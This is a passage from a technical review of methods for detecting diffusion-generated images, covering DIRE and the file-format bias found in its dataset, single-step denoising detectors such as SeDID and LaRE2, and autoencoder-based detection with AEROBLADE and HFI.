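The first inversion step starts from the clean image at noise scale 0, where the best noise estimate is zero, so stepping to noise scale h leaves the image unchanged. The step back uses the noise estimate at h. For a pattern with variance v across the data, the round trip keeps a fraction v/(v + h^2) of its strength, which is the factor by which the best denoiser shrinks that pattern under noise of variance h^2. With h = 0.1, a pattern with variance 1 keeps 99 percent of its strength, while one with variance 0.01 keeps only half. Fine detail tends to have low variance, so an error map should show mostly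 fine detail.

The maps that Wang and colleagues published fit this. The maps of real photographs followed the outlines of objects and contained a wider range of spatial frequencies, while those of generated images looked messy. Wang and colleagues took this as confirmation that a diffusion model has more trouble reconstructing real images. But any two images, real or generated, would show the same difference if one had more fine texture than the other.

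### Does the reason for a low error hold?

In arguing for DIRE, Wang and colleagues assume that every reconstruction belongs to the set of images the model can produce, which includes generated images but not photographs.

The differential equation casts doubt on this picture. If the denoiser is smooth, exactly one path runs through every point, so following the path back from the noise recovers the starting image, whether it is a real photograph, a generated image or a page of text. Exact inversion sends an unfamiliar image to noise that may be unusual for the model, but does not pull the image into the model's set. Any pull must come from the finite step length, and in the one-pixel case it acts on every value in the same proportion, including values that the same coarse sampler has just generated.

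The average error can still differ between the two classes because it grows with the spread of the values. If the real values have a standard deviation 20 percent larger than the model assumes, their average error is also 20 percent larger, as DIRE requires. If their standard deviation is 20 percent smaller, their average error is also 20 percent smaller and the score reverses, as it does for the denoising error.

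Coarse sampling does create a small difference in the expected direction. A sampler that goes from noise scale 2 to noise scale 1 in one step multiplies each value by 0.6 instead of the exact 0.632. Its outputs therefore vary about 5 percent less than the data, and their reconstruction error is about 5 percent lower. This gives DIRE a possible signal even with a perfect denoiser, but the signal fades as the generator takes more steps. Imperfect denoisers may add to the difference, since a trained network can behave less regularly on images unlike its own output. The size of this second effect has to be measured by experiment.

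Qi, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A Difference-in-Difference Approach to Detecting AI-Generated Images*, keep the original explanation and use it to show why detection gets harder. They write a reconstruction as the nearest image in the model's set plus a disturbance. A generated image is its own nearest image, so its error is only the disturbance, while a photograph's error also includes its distance to the set. That distance is large for a weak generator and makes up most of the error, but for a strong generator it is so small that the disturbance hides it. They attribute the disturbance to randomness during reconstruction. DDIM inversion has no randomness, so for DIRE the disturbance would have to be the step error described above.

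### A link to the likelihood

There is also a mathematical route from the reconstruction error to the likelihood. If the deterministic sampler f turns noise z into an image x and is invertible, the density of x follows from the formula for normalizing flows:

log p(x) = log p_z(z) - log |det J|

Here J is the matrix of derivatives of f at z. Its determinant is impractical to compute for a large image, but a chain of approximations replaces it:

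1. The logarithm of the determinant equals the trace of the matrix logarithm of J. The first term in the series for that logarithm is J - I, where I is the identity matrix, so the trace of J can stand in for the log determinant, up to a constant.
2. For a random vector d whose entries are independent with mean zero and equal variance, the average of d · Jd divided by that variance equals the trace of J.
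3. A single vector d replaces the average.
4. For a small d, the product Jd is close to f(z + d) - f(z).

Now let z be the true noise behind the image and z + d the slightly wrong noise that the inversion finds. Then f(z) is the original x, and f(z + d) is the reconstruction x'. Up to constants and scale, the result is

log p(x) ≈ log p_z(z) - d · (x' - x) / ||d||^2

so the difference between image and reconstruction appears inside an estimate of the log likelihood.

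The approximations are too rough to justify treating a small reconstruction error as a sign of high likelihood. Step 1 works only if the sampler changes its input little. To produce a pattern with standard deviation 0.1, the sampler must shrink unit noise tenfold. The true logarithm is then -2.30, but the first term of the series gives -0.90. At a standard deviation of 0.01, the values are -4.61 and -0.99. Fine detail in photographs consists of many such weak patterns, so the approximation misses most of their contribution.

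Steps 2 and 3 assume a random d that is independent of the image, but the image completely determines the inversion error. Dividing by ||d||^2 also gives the average of J's diagonal entries instead of their sum, so the term is too small by a factor of almost 200,000, the number of pixel values in the 256 by 256 images that DIRE uses.

The formula also depends on d and the sign of x' - x. DIRE has neither, because d depends on the true noise behind a photograph, which nobody knows, and the detector discards the sign by taking absolute values. In the one-pixel case, the sampler multiplies all noise by the same constant, so x' - x is that constant times d, and the last term of the formula is identical for every x. There, only log p_z(z) distinguishes probable values from improbable ones, and the error map does not contain it. Even an exact link between the error and the likelihood would be of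 limited use, because the likelihood often ranks images in the wrong order.

### The original results

The theory doesn't settle the question, so it has to be tested by experiment, and the first results looked decisive. Wang and colleagues built a dataset called DiffusionForensics with ten subsets. Eight contain real bedroom photographs from LSUN and bedrooms generated by eight diffusion models. Four of these models (ADM, DDPM, iDDPM and PNDM) generate bedrooms without a prompt. The other four (LDM, two versions of Stable Diffusion, and VQ-Diffusion) received the prompt "A photo of bedroom". The last two subsets pair photographs from ImageNet with images from ADM and Stable Diffusion. The dataset also includes a reconstruction and an error map for every image.

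Four existing detectors, used as released, averaged between 51 and 59 percent accuracy on the eight bedroom generators, where guessing gives 50 percent. Wang and colleagues retrained three detectors on ADM's images, which then averaged 87 to 92 percent. DIRE, also trained only on ADM's images, averaged 99.9 percent with an AP of 1.00.

DIRE also generalised between diffusion models and a generator of a different kind, which the reasoning behind it gave little cause to expect. Wang and colleagues trained one classifier on images from StyleGAN, a generative adversarial network (GAN), which uses no diffusion. With ADM still doing the reconstruction, this classifier averaged 97.9 percent on the diffusion models. A classifier trained on ADM's images recognised StyleGAN's with 99.9 percent accuracy. It is unclear why ADM should reconstruct StyleGAN's images especially well, since they do not come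 from its sampler. Wang and colleagues suggested that the error map may capture properties of other kinds of generators too.

They also changed what the classifier receives, again training on ADM's images alone. The table gives its accuracy in percent.

| Input to the classifier | ADM | DDPM | iDDPM | PNDM | Stable Diffusion 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction only | 100 | 57.1 | 49.7 | 87.1 | 46.9 |
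| Original image | 100 | 87.3 | 100 | 77.8 | 77.4 |
| Original image and error map | 100 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 99.2 | 62.4 |
| Error map without the absolute value | 100 | 99.4 | 100 | 98.2 | 87.0 |
| Error map | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99.7 | 99.7 |

Every version was perfect on ADM, the generator it had trained on, so the versions differ only in how well they transfer to other generators. The error map alone transferred best. Adding the original image to it or keeping the sign of the differences made detection of Stable Diffusion much worse.

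Using more inversion steps also improved accuracy. On Stable Diffusion, it rose from 87.5 percent with 5 steps to 98.2 with 10, 99.7 with 20 and 99.9 with 50. This fits the idea that a real photograph cannot be reconstructed with any number of steps. It is harder to explain if the signal comes from step error, which should shrink for both real and generated images as the steps get shorter.

Finally, Wang and colleagues altered the test images with three strengths of Gaussian blur and with JPEG compression at quality 65 and at quality 30, which removes a lot of detail. DIRE's performance did not drop in any of these tests. Two of the detectors they had retrained on ordinary images performed much worse under the same compression.

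### The file format of the error maps

Ricker and colleagues used DIRE as a baseline for their own detector, AEROBLADE. They followed the official instructions and used the released code and classifier. They tested DIRE on images from seven newer generators, including three versions each of Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, and on real photographs from the web collection LAION. Its AP was between 0.457 and 0.513, no better than guessing, and its TPR at 5% FPR was zero for every generator. DIRE labelled almost every image as generated, including the real ones.

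They traced the failure to the file format of the saved error maps. The script that computes a map saves it with the same extension as the input image, and the image library compresses it accordingly. The photographs in LSUN are JPEG files, so the maps of real images were also saved as JPEGs, at quality 95. The generated images and their maps were PNG files, which preserve every pixel value. JPEG rounds the frequencies inside each block of 8 by 8 pixels, which leaves traces that a neural network can easily learn. All the real maps in the dataset had these traces, and none of the generated maps did.

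Two experiments showed that the classifiers relied on these traces. In the first, Ricker and colleagues tested five combinations of classifier and test set on the official test maps. With the files as released, the accuracies were between 0.996 and 1.000. They then converted the maps of the generated images to JPEG at quality 95, changing nothing else. All five accuracies fell to about 0.50, with APs between 0.52 and 0.67, because the classifiers now classified practically everything as real.

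The second experiment contained no real images. Ricker and colleagues took 1,000 error maps of images from ADM, split them into two halves and labelled one half "real". When all the files were PNG, the accuracy was about 0.50, as expected for two halves of the same set. After they converted the "real" half to JPEG, the accuracy rose to between 0.997 and 0.999 because the classifiers were separating the halves by file format.

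This also explains the failure on the newer generators. The maps in that test were uncompressed, and the classifier had learned to associate uncompressed maps with generated images.

A format difference that runs through the whole dataset would make a detector seem to transfer to any new generator, including GANs. The difference would also survive blur and compression of the input if the altered images kept their old file types, because each map would still have the same extension as its image. This probably explains the original perfect robustness results, although Ricker and colleagues did not rerun those tests. The ablations are also hard to interpret, because they compare how well different inputs transfer, and the format may have marked some inputs more clearly than others.

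The experiments show that these classifiers did not need a genuine signal in the error maps, though the maps may still contain one. Ricker and colleagues called for a new evaluation without the bias. Since no uncompressed originals exist for the LSUN photographs, they suggested compressing the generated images with the same JPEG settings before computing the maps. Saving all maps as PNG would solve only part of the problem, because the real photographs would still carry JPEG traces that the generated images lack, and the reconstruction error itself could reflect the compression.

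On their project page, Wang, Bao and colleagues (2023) announced the release of their code, dataset and trained models on 27 August 2023. In May 2024 that was still the latest entry, and the page contained no response to the finding.

### Retests since 2024

Ricker and colleagues also measured the full round trip without a classifier, so that training could not make the detector rely on file format. They used images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, with 250 images per dataset. To favor the detector, they gave it the matching autoencoder and denoiser and an automatically written caption to guide the denoising. They encoded each image, inverted it for a chosen number of steps out of 50, denoised it again, decoded it and measured the LPIPS distance to the original.

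One or two steps gave almost the same AP as using the autoencoder alone. With more steps the AP fell noticeably, and the full 50 steps, which correspond to DIRE's reconstruction, did not improve the result. This is the most direct evidence on the underlying signal, and it suggests that the long chain adds error that has little to do with where an image came from. The test covered only one distance and two latent diffusion models, and a classifier that uses the whole error map might find patterns that an average distance misses.

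Other comparisons retrained DIRE, with mixed results. *RA-Det* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), by a group unconnected with the original paper, tested two versions of DIRE on 16 sets of generated images, eight from GANs or GAN-based collections and eight from diffusion models.

| Training images for DIRE | Average accuracy, 8 GAN sets | Average accuracy, 8 diffusion sets | All 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
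| ADM (diffusion) | 50.8% | 92.3% | 71.5% |
| ProGAN (GAN) | 77.4% | 60.0% | 68.7% |

The version trained on ADM was at chance on all the GAN sets, where the original DIRE had been almost perfect on StyleGAN. It scored 92.3 percent on diffusion models, but the RA-Det team attribute much of that to bias in the data. They say the real photographs were JPEG files of varying size and quality, while the generated images were PNG files, often of fixed size. They add that DIRE's accuracy drops substantially once these differences are removed, but give no figures. The explanation is plausible, since several of the eight diffusion generators also appear in the GenImage benchmark, where the real images come from JPEG files and the generated ones are PNG, as *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) notes.

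Qi and colleagues retrained DIRE in 2026 and came close to the original figures. Trained on 40,000 photographs from ImageNet and 40,000 images from ADM, DIRE averaged 99.4 percent accuracy on 12 test sets. With a smaller training set from LAION and a newer generator, Kandinsky 3, it averaged 93.0 percent, and with SDXL, a later version of Stable Diffusion, it averaged 94.8 percent. But their setup followed the original one, with real images as JPEG and generated images as PNG. Either a genuine signal or the difference in format could explain the high accuracy, so the retest cannot show which one DIRE detected.

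Their own detector, DID, reconstructs the image twice. If x' is the reconstruction of x, and x'' is the reconstruction of x', it computes

|x - x'| - |x' - x''|

The disturbance should be similar in both rounds, so subtracting one round's error from the other's should cancel it and leave the distance between a photograph and the model's set. DID trains one classifier on this difference and another on the ordinary error map, and it labels an image real only if both classifiers do.

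In the one-pixel example with one step, x is reconstructed first as 0.9x and then as 0.81x. The two errors are 0.1x and 0.09x, so they differ by only 0.01x. The step error nearly cancels, but it was the whole error in this example, so almost nothing remains for either real or generated values. DID can therefore help only if real photographs have an error beyond the step error.

The measured gains were small. DID reached 94.6 percent against DIRE's 93.0 with Kandinsky 3 as the training generator, and 96.4 against 94.8 with SDXL. Qi and colleagues report these gains as improvements of 23 and 31 percent, measured relative to DIRE's remaining mistakes. In a smaller experiment with a tenth of the LAION training data, the twice-reconstructed difference alone beat DIRE on bedrooms from PNDM, by 81.5 to 67.5 percent, but lost to it on bedrooms from ADM, by 69.0 to 84.0. ADM was also the reconstruction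 model, so DIRE worked best where the generator and the reconstruction model matched. This pattern follows from the original reasoning, and a shared format difference would not by itself explain why the ranking depends on the generator.

Qi and colleagues also checked DID with PNG files only, but a comparable check of DIRE would have to go further. It would need to give real and generated images the same compression and size before inversion, save every map without loss, train a new classifier on the maps, and compare its accuracy with that of the same classifier trained on the raw images. Detectors such as FakeInversion, which inverts images with Stable Diffusion instead of ADM, build on the idea of inversion but do not settle how much of DIRE's original accuracy came from the images.

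## Detecting generated images from single denoising steps

DIRE passes each image through the denoiser about 40 times. In *LaRE²*, Luo, Du and colleagues (2024) measured more than two seconds per image on an Nvidia Tesla V100 graphics card, so one card would need over three weeks to check a million images. Long chains of steps also accumulate errors that obscure the signal. *Timestep Rescheduling in Diffusion Inversion* (2026) reports that the inversion error is large at the lowest noise levels, falls quickly, and rises again towards pure noise. Comparing only the original and the final reconstruction mixes all these errors together, so several groups have tested images at one noise level instead.

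### SeDID: one step out and one step back

In *Exposing the Fake*, Ma, Duan and colleagues (2023) adapted SecMI, a membership inference test, which predicts whether an image was in a model's training set. Duan, Kong and colleagues (2023) introduced SecMI in *Are Diffusion Models Vulnerable to Membership Inference Attacks?* SecMI measures the denoiser's error at single steps of the chain. Training images tend to have lower step errors than held-out ones, as *Dual-Model Defense* (2024) notes. Ma and colleagues reasoned that a model fits its own output even better, so generated images should have the lowest errors.

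Their detector, SeDID, uses a chosen noise level t and a step of d levels:

1. Invert the image with DDIM, d levels at a time, until it reaches level t. Call the result x_t.
2. Take one more inversion step, to level t + d.
3. Take one denoising step back to level t.
4. Measure the squared distance between the result and x_t.

As a formula,

E(t, d) = || back(out(x_t)) - x_t ||^2

where "out" is the inversion step and "back" the denoising step. With the noise scale s_t from the previous section, this equals

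E(t, d) = a_t (s_(t+d) - s_t)^2 || e_theta(x_(t+d), t+d) - e_theta(x_t, t) ||^2

At a given level, the score therefore depends only on how much the noise estimate changes over one step, a local version of the bend that DiffPath adds up along the whole path. Errors from the earlier inversion steps shift the point where SeDID measures this change, but they are not added to the score. SeDID still has to run the inversion up to level t first, so it saves less computation than a method that jumps there directly.

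The statistical variant labels an image as generated if E falls below a threshold. The neural variant feeds the intermediate results of the two paths at level t to a ResNet-18, a small image classifier. Ma and colleagues tested both on datasets of 50,000 real and 50,000 generated images, each 32 by 32 pixels, and trained the classifier on a tenth of the images. Their baseline was an earlier membership test that compares the added noise with the predicted noise. The table gives AUROCs.

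| Detector | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | CelebA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.529 | 0.530 | 1.000 | 0.687 |
| SeDID, statistical | 0.887 | 0.927 | 0.998 | 0.937 |
| SeDID, neural | 0.890 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.963 |

In each case, the same model generated the images and computed the error, which is the easiest setting for such a detector. Ma and colleagues did not compare SeDID with DIRE.

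Ricker and colleagues later tested the statistical variant of SeDID on text-to-image models. No code was public, so they wrote their own version and chose the settings that worked best, 50 steps in total with the error measured at step 25. They ran it with the matching model for each generator except Midjourney, for which they used Stable Diffusion 2.1.

| Generator | AP | TPR at 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|
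| Stable Diffusion 1.1 | 0.484 | 0.049 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.783 | 0.308 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.713 | 0.205 |
| Kandinsky 2.1 | 0.728 | 0.259 |
| Midjourney 4 | 0.376 | 0.005 |
| Midjourney 5 | 0.401 | 0.011 |
| Midjourney 5.1 | 0.403 | 0.012 |

Even the best result misses more than two thirds of the generated images at a false alarm rate of 5 percent. The Midjourney results are below chance, so the generated images in that set tended to have higher errors than the real ones. A reimplementation can perform worse than the original, but the matching model should have given SeDID a clear advantage on the other four generators.

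### LaRE2: one noising, one prediction

Luo and colleagues dropped the inversion altogether. Their LaRE (latent reconstruction error) uses the denoising error on which diffusion models train. The encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5 turns the image into a latent code z, the tester mixes in noise at step 200 of 1,000, and the denoiser estimates that noise once. The squared difference, averaged over four draws of noise e_i, is

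LaRE = (1/4) sum over i of (e_i - e_theta(sqrt(a_t) z + sqrt(1 - a_t) e_i, t))^2

The square applies to each entry separately, so the result is a map of 32 by 32 positions with four values each. Computing it is eight times faster than computing DIRE's error map.

To check that the error at a single denoising step differs between real and generated images, Luo and colleagues ran a latent diffusion model on 1,000 of each. The real images had the higher average error throughout, with the clearest gap between steps 100 and 500. But a later experiment suggests that the two groups overlap a great deal, since a classifier that saw only the error maps reached 66.2 percent accuracy on GenImage, where guessing gives 50.

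The maps also vary with the content of the picture, with low errors on smooth backgrounds and high errors on detailed objects, in line with the plain-image problem. Luo and colleagues therefore use the map to guide a second classifier that takes the image itself as input, and call the whole system LaRE2. A ResNet-50 pre-trained with CLIP turns the image into a grid of features. Two modules then use the error map, shrunk to the same grid. One computes a weighted average of the features across grid positions and adds a term from the error map to the weights, so that the error affects how much each position counts. The other turns the average error into a factor between 0 and 1 for each type of feature. A final layer combines both outputs with the ordinary image features.

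The next table shows what each part contributes. Luo and colleagues trained these classifiers on images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and tested them on all eight generators in GenImage.

| Input | Accuracy | AP |
|---|---|---|
| Image only | 73.1% | 0.923 |
| Error map only | 66.2% | 0.683 |
| Image features and error map, joined | 76.8% | 0.935 |
| Image features guided by the error map | 84.5% | 0.995 |

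Most of the gain came on images from generators unlike the one used in training. Accuracy rose from 51.8 to 94.6 percent on images from VQDM, but only from 50.4 to 63.7 percent on those from BigGAN, a GAN. The AP for BigGAN was 0.997, so the classifier ranked its images almost perfectly against real ones, but the cut-off learned on Stable Diffusion separated the two poorly.

Averaged over training on each of the eight generators in turn, LaRE2 reached 79.1 percent on the full benchmark, and Luo and colleagues' retrained DIRE reached 67.2 percent. Midjourney was the hardest generator, with 66.4 percent for LaRE2 and 65.0 percent for DIRE. GenImage stores its photographs as JPEGs and its generated images as PNGs, which may have raised all of these figures. The results support using the error map as an aid to an image classifier, but not as a detector by itself.

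### Scoring the shape of the learned density

Brokman, Giloni and colleagues (2025), in *Manifold Induced Biases for Zero-shot and Few-shot Detection of Generated Images*, borrow from the detection of machine-written text the idea that generated examples lie near local peaks of the model's density. At a peak, the log density has a small gradient and curves downwards in every direction, so they measure the gradient and curvature around the image. They train no classifier and do not use the size of the denoising error.

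The tester adds noise u of a fixed length in many random directions, at a low noise level. The resulting points form a sphere around the image, and the denoiser estimates the score function g = grad log p_t at each. The curvature K measures how strongly the gradient directions inside the sphere point inwards, and D is the average length of g on its surface. Computing K directly would require derivatives of g throughout the sphere. By the divergence theorem, however, the total flow out through a surface equals the divergence inside it, so values on the surface are enough:

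K - D = - average over u of (g/||g||) · (u + g)

A third term measures whether the average predicted clean image is biased towards the original. Brokman and colleagues add the three terms, using Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 64 directions per image and automatic captions. They convert the noise, the estimate and the image to CLIP features before comparing them. The derivation does not cover this conversion, so the detector is only loosely based on the geometry.

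The premise that generated images lie near density peaks is also open to doubt, since high-dimensional samples rarely do. Brokman and colleagues' main evidence is a small diffusion model of points in a plane, where 94 of 100 generated points ended near one of three peaks. But "near" meant inside a region that holds about 95 percent of each cluster, so a model that reproduced the data distribution perfectly, with no pull towards the peaks, would give about the same result.

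The detector still works on many generators. Over about 200,000 images from some 20 generators, it averaged an AUROC of 0.835 and an accuracy of 74.1 percent, with a threshold set using only 1,000 real images. Two other training-free detectors averaged AUROCs of 0.439 and 0.444 in the same test. The second figure is AEROBLADE's, but it is a poor measure of that method, because Brokman and colleagues describe the expected direction of its score backwards and ran it with only the Kandinsky autoencoder.

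| Generator | AUROC |
|---|---|
| GauGAN | 0.977 |
| ProGAN | 0.969 |
| GLIDE (three versions) | 0.946 to 0.959 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.796 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.782 |
| ADM | 0.681 |
| Midjourney | 0.628 |

Images from older GANs were much easier to detect than those from Stable Diffusion 1.4, which should have been the easiest if the score measured the peaks of that model's own density. Brokman and colleagues acknowledge that no theory explains why the method transfers to other generators, and suggest that models trained on similar data may share biases. A simpler possibility is that the score partly responds to visible flaws, which are more common in older generators. The method is also fairly slow, taking 2.1 seconds per image on an Nvidia A100 with only 16 directions.

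### What the noise level changes

The noise level can decide whether a detector works at all. SeDID's AUROCs, with a step of 165 levels, show this most clearly:

| Noise level t | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 165 | 0.495 | 0.128 | 0.999 |
| 330 | 0.542 | 0.061 | 0.421 |
| 495 | 0.570 | 0.513 | 0.224 |
| 660 | 0.567 | 0.497 | 0.187 |
| 825 | 0.865 | 0.983 | 0.000 |
| 990 | 0.888 | 1.000 | 0.000 |

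On CelebA, SeDID separates the classes almost perfectly at levels 165 and 990, but in opposite directions. Ma and colleagues leave this behaviour to future work. They picked the best level for each dataset by looking at the results, which a tester without labelled examples cannot do. The last row, level 990, is also puzzling because one more step of 165 would run past the end of the 1,000-step chain.

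A simple model of images as sums of patterns offers a possible explanation. Suppose the images combine a strong, coarse pattern with variance 1 and a weak, fine one with variance 0.01, and the denoiser is perfect. For a step from noise scale 0.1 to 0.2, the weak pattern contributes about twice as much to SeDID's error as the strong one. For a step from scale 1 to 2, the strong pattern contributes about 3,000 times as much as the weak one. The error therefore depends mainly on fine texture at low noise levels and on coarse layout at high ones. If a generator produces too little texture but too much contrast between large areas, its images have lower error than real images at low levels and higher error at high levels.

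LaRE2 is less exposed to such reversals because its classifier learns from examples what a high error means. Its accuracy was stable for steps between 150 and 300 and tended to fall outside that range. Brokman and colleagues' average fell only from 0.835 to 0.815 when they changed the noise a hundredfold, though the effect varied between generators. Their results table shows the noise increasing, but their appendix describes it as decreasing, so the direction of the effect is unclear.

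*Deepfake Detection Generalization with Diffusion Noise* (2026) found that a classifier that uses noise from ADM to detect synthetic faces works better at lower noise levels. But even at level 1, a classifier trained on one face generator caught 95 percent of Midjourney's images and only 0.1 percent of those from another generator, DiffFace, so a good noise level does not make a detector work on all generators.

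### Generated images and training images look alike

Membership tests and detectors of generated images both flag images with low errors, so membership tests can flag generated images and detectors can flag training images. Floros, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Dragotti (2024), in *Tracing the Roots*, measured denoising errors for a model trained on celebrity faces. Generated images had the lowest average error, followed by training images and then faces from another collection. They then set an error threshold to pick out training images. The table gives the share of each kind of image that fell below it.

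| Training data, noise level | Generated images | Training images | Other real images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, t = 200 | 66.6% | 62.2% | 42.8% |
| CelebA-HQ, t = 50 | 92.4% | 64.1% | 48.3% |
| CelebA-HQ, t = 300 | 96.7% | 85.9% | 29.2% |

Used to detect generated images, the rule in the last row would catch nearly all of them, but it would also wrongly flag 86 percent of the real faces in the training set and 29 percent of the other real faces. Part of this difference comes from the collections themselves, since a classifier with no access to the diffusion model could tell the two collections of real faces apart with an AUROC of 0.944. On CIFAR-10, where the two real collections are very similar, the three groups fall in the same order with smaller gaps.

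Ma and colleagues took their real images from the models' own training data, so SeDID's scores measure how well it tells generated images from training images and may not carry over to new photographs. Ricker and colleagues took theirs from LAION-5B, the web collection that also supplied Stable Diffusion's training images, so some of their photographs may have been training images too.

Adjusting for plain images does not remove the confusion, because generated images and training images can both have errors that are unusually low for their content. *Probing Local Conditional Fit for Diffusion Model Membership Inference* (2026) describes a membership test that makes this adjustment by using examples outside the training set to predict a separate threshold for each image.

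Detection improves with more measurements. Floros and colleagues recorded the error and the size of its gradients at all 1,000 noise levels, then trained a linear classifier to sort images into generated, training and other. It was right 71.1 percent of the time on CIFAR-10 and 94.1 percent on CelebA-HQ, compared with 33 percent for guessing. But this takes about as long as generating an image with the full chain, so it loses the speed of a single step. The classifier also labelled 1,682 of 30,029 generated images as training images, and many of these closely resembled real images from the training set. These may be near copies of images the model memorised, so their error would be low both because the model generated them and because it was trained on nearly the same images.

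Zhao, Meintz and colleagues (2026), in *MGI*, tested the confusion on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1 after further training on 2,500 photographs. They used CLiD, a membership test that compares denoising errors with and without the caption. At a false positive rate of 1 percent, CLiD identified 36.2 percent of the training photographs for version 1.4 and 31.5 percent for version 2.1 when the other images were held-out photographs. It identified none when the other images were generated by the models themselves, because those images scored as high as the training photographs or higher. Training so much on so few photographs probably made the models memorize them unusually well.

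Zhao and colleagues instead separated the two groups with the autoencoder. They divided the error of a first pass through it by the error of a second pass, and this ratio identified at least 99.9 percent of cases at the same false positive rate. This works because the decoder did not produce the photographs, even those the model memorised.

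## Detecting generated images with the autoencoder alone

AEROBLADE, the detector that Ricker and colleagues published in 2024, uses only the autoencoder of a latent diffusion model. For an image x, an encoder E and a decoder D, it computes the error

error_i(x) = d(x, D_i(E_i(x)))

The index i marks one autoencoder, and d is the LPIPS distance. The detector score is the smallest error over several autoencoders:

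score(x) = min over i of error_i(x)

This method assumes that the autoencoder used to generate an image will reconstruct it best. An image with a score below the threshold counts as generated. The method needs no training. In *Déjà VAE*, Pandey (2026) timed it at 0.7 seconds per image on a laptop, using three autoencoders.

### Why a decoder's output survives a second pass

The autoencoder of the early Stable Diffusion models replaces the 192 colour values in each block of 8 by 8 pixels with four numbers, so its decoder can produce only a small share of all possible images. Encoding and decoding a photograph therefore usually changes it, but should leave an image made by the decoder almost the same.

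For example, an autoencoder might store the average of two neighbouring pixels and write that average into both. It would encode the values (10, 14) as 12 and decode that to (12, 12), an error of 2 at each pixel. Encoding and decoding (12, 12) would leave it unchanged.

The same example shows where the method can fail. A photographed patch of clear sky with the values (12, 12) also has no error. A second model might use the same encoder but a decoder that turns the code 12 into (11, 13). Its own autoencoder returns that pair unchanged, but the first autoencoder turns it into (12, 12), so the first autoencoder can miss the second model's images even though they share an encoder. An autoencoder that stores both values returns every image unchanged, so its error cannot separate photographs from generated images.

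In practice, an autoencoder does not reproduce its own outputs exactly. It is trained to decode images that resemble the originals, but not to recover the same code from a decoded image. The theory therefore predicts a small error for generated images, and experiments are needed to show whether it is small enough to distinguish them from real ones.

### The test on seven generators

Ricker and colleagues collected 1,000 images from each of seven generators: Stable Diffusion 1.1, 1.5 and 2.1, Kandinsky 2.1, and versions 4, 5 and 5.1 of Midjourney. Their real images were 1,000 photographs from LAION, cropped to 512 by 512 pixels. They extracted prompts from these photographs and used them to generate images with the four open models, so the subjects matched. The Midjourney images came from the company's public Discord server and had other subjects.

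Using the smallest reconstruction error from three autoencoders as the score gave an AP between 0.978 and 0.999 and a TPR at 5% FPR between 0.963 and 0.999. A classifier trained on 400,000 images did slightly better, with an AP of 1.000 on every generator. The table shows how the AP depends on the autoencoder.

| Autoencoder | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Kandinsky 2.1 | Midjourney 5 |
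|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 | 0.991 | 0.777 | 0.878 | 0.933 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 0.722 | 0.996 | 0.879 | 0.998 |
| Kandinsky 2.1 | 0.552 | 0.623 | 0.999 | 0.882 |
| Smallest error of the three | 0.978 | 0.994 | 0.999 | 0.997 |

Detection always worked best with the autoencoder of the model that generated the images. With Kandinsky's autoencoder, images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 were almost indistinguishable from photographs. Midjourney does not publish its autoencoder, but Stable Diffusion 2's detected Midjourney images almost perfectly and gave the smallest reconstruction error for more than 99 percent of them, so the two autoencoders are probably very similar.

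The autoencoder that reconstructs an image with the smallest error also identifies its source. For the open models, this was the generating model's own autoencoder for essentially every image. The method can only narrow the source down to a family of models that share an autoencoder, such as Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.5.

### What raises and lowers the error

Detection depends heavily on the distance used to compare an image with its reconstruction. Squared error gave an AP of only 0.534 on Stable Diffusion 1.1 and at most 0.886 on any generator. LPIPS with VGG16, an image classifier, reached at least 0.957 on every generator, but with the smaller AlexNet it reached only 0.755 on Stable Diffusion 1.1. Of VGG16's five layers, the second worked best on its own. The deeper layers, which respond to larger areas of the image, did worse, so the useful differences are in fine detail.

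Ricker and colleagues also cut the images into patches of 128 by 128 pixels and used each patch's size as a JPEG file to measure its complexity. The reconstruction error rose clearly with complexity in photographs but much less in generated images, so complex patches separated the two classes best. Plain patches had low errors whatever their origin, which makes generated logos and similar graphics hard to detect. Ricker and colleagues consider such graphics less harmful than photorealistic images.

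The error can also be mapped across the image instead of averaged. Ricker and colleagues replaced a random rectangle in each of several photographs, using the inpainting version of Stable Diffusion 1.5. The replaced region had low error, and it stood out most clearly where the surroundings were complex. They published examples but did not measure how accurately the maps locate an edit. If the editing software decodes the whole picture and does not paste the original pixels back around the edit, the error should be low everywhere, which would hide the edit.

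### The denoiser adds little

When Ricker and colleagues retested the DDIM round trip on two Stable Diffusion models, adding more than one or two steps lowered the AP, most of all in the deeper LPIPS layers. If the denoiser left a useful trace of its own, including it in the reconstruction should have improved detection.

Photographs passed through the autoencoder without any denoising also carry the trace. Pandey measured how much an image's features change in DINOv3, a network trained on images without labels, when an autoencoder reconstructs the image. This measure distinguished photographs from their reconstructions with an AUROC of 0.99. *Aligned Datasets Improve Detection of Latent Diffusion-Generated Images* (2024) trains a classifier with such reconstructions as the generated examples, without running the denoiser.

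For latent diffusion models, most of the usable trace comes from the decoder. AEROBLADE tests whether an image has passed through a particular decoder, so it would probably also classify as generated a photograph that someone has only encoded and decoded with that autoencoder.

Ricker and colleagues suggest that a company releasing a closed model could publish only the autoencoder. Others could then detect the model's images, while the company kept the denoiser, usually the more valuable part, secret.

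### HFI: subtracting the error of a blurred copy

Choi, Park and colleagues (2024), in *HFI*, showed that plain backgrounds can mislead AEROBLADE even on photorealistic pictures. They tested it on 1,000 ImageNet photographs of jack-o'-lanterns, many with plain backgrounds. Using the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5, AEROBLADE struggled to separate these photographs from pictures of the same subject made by Stable Diffusion 2.

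Their remedy relies on aliasing. A grid of samples cannot represent a pattern finer than its spacing, and such a pattern reappears as a coarser one that was not in the original, like the moiré on a photograph of a striped shirt. Choi and colleagues treat the autoencoder as a sampling grid and expect it to distort the fine detail of photographs in this way. To isolate that effect, they subtract the error of a slightly blurred copy:

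HFI(x) = d(x, D(E(x))) - d(F(x), D(E(F(x))))

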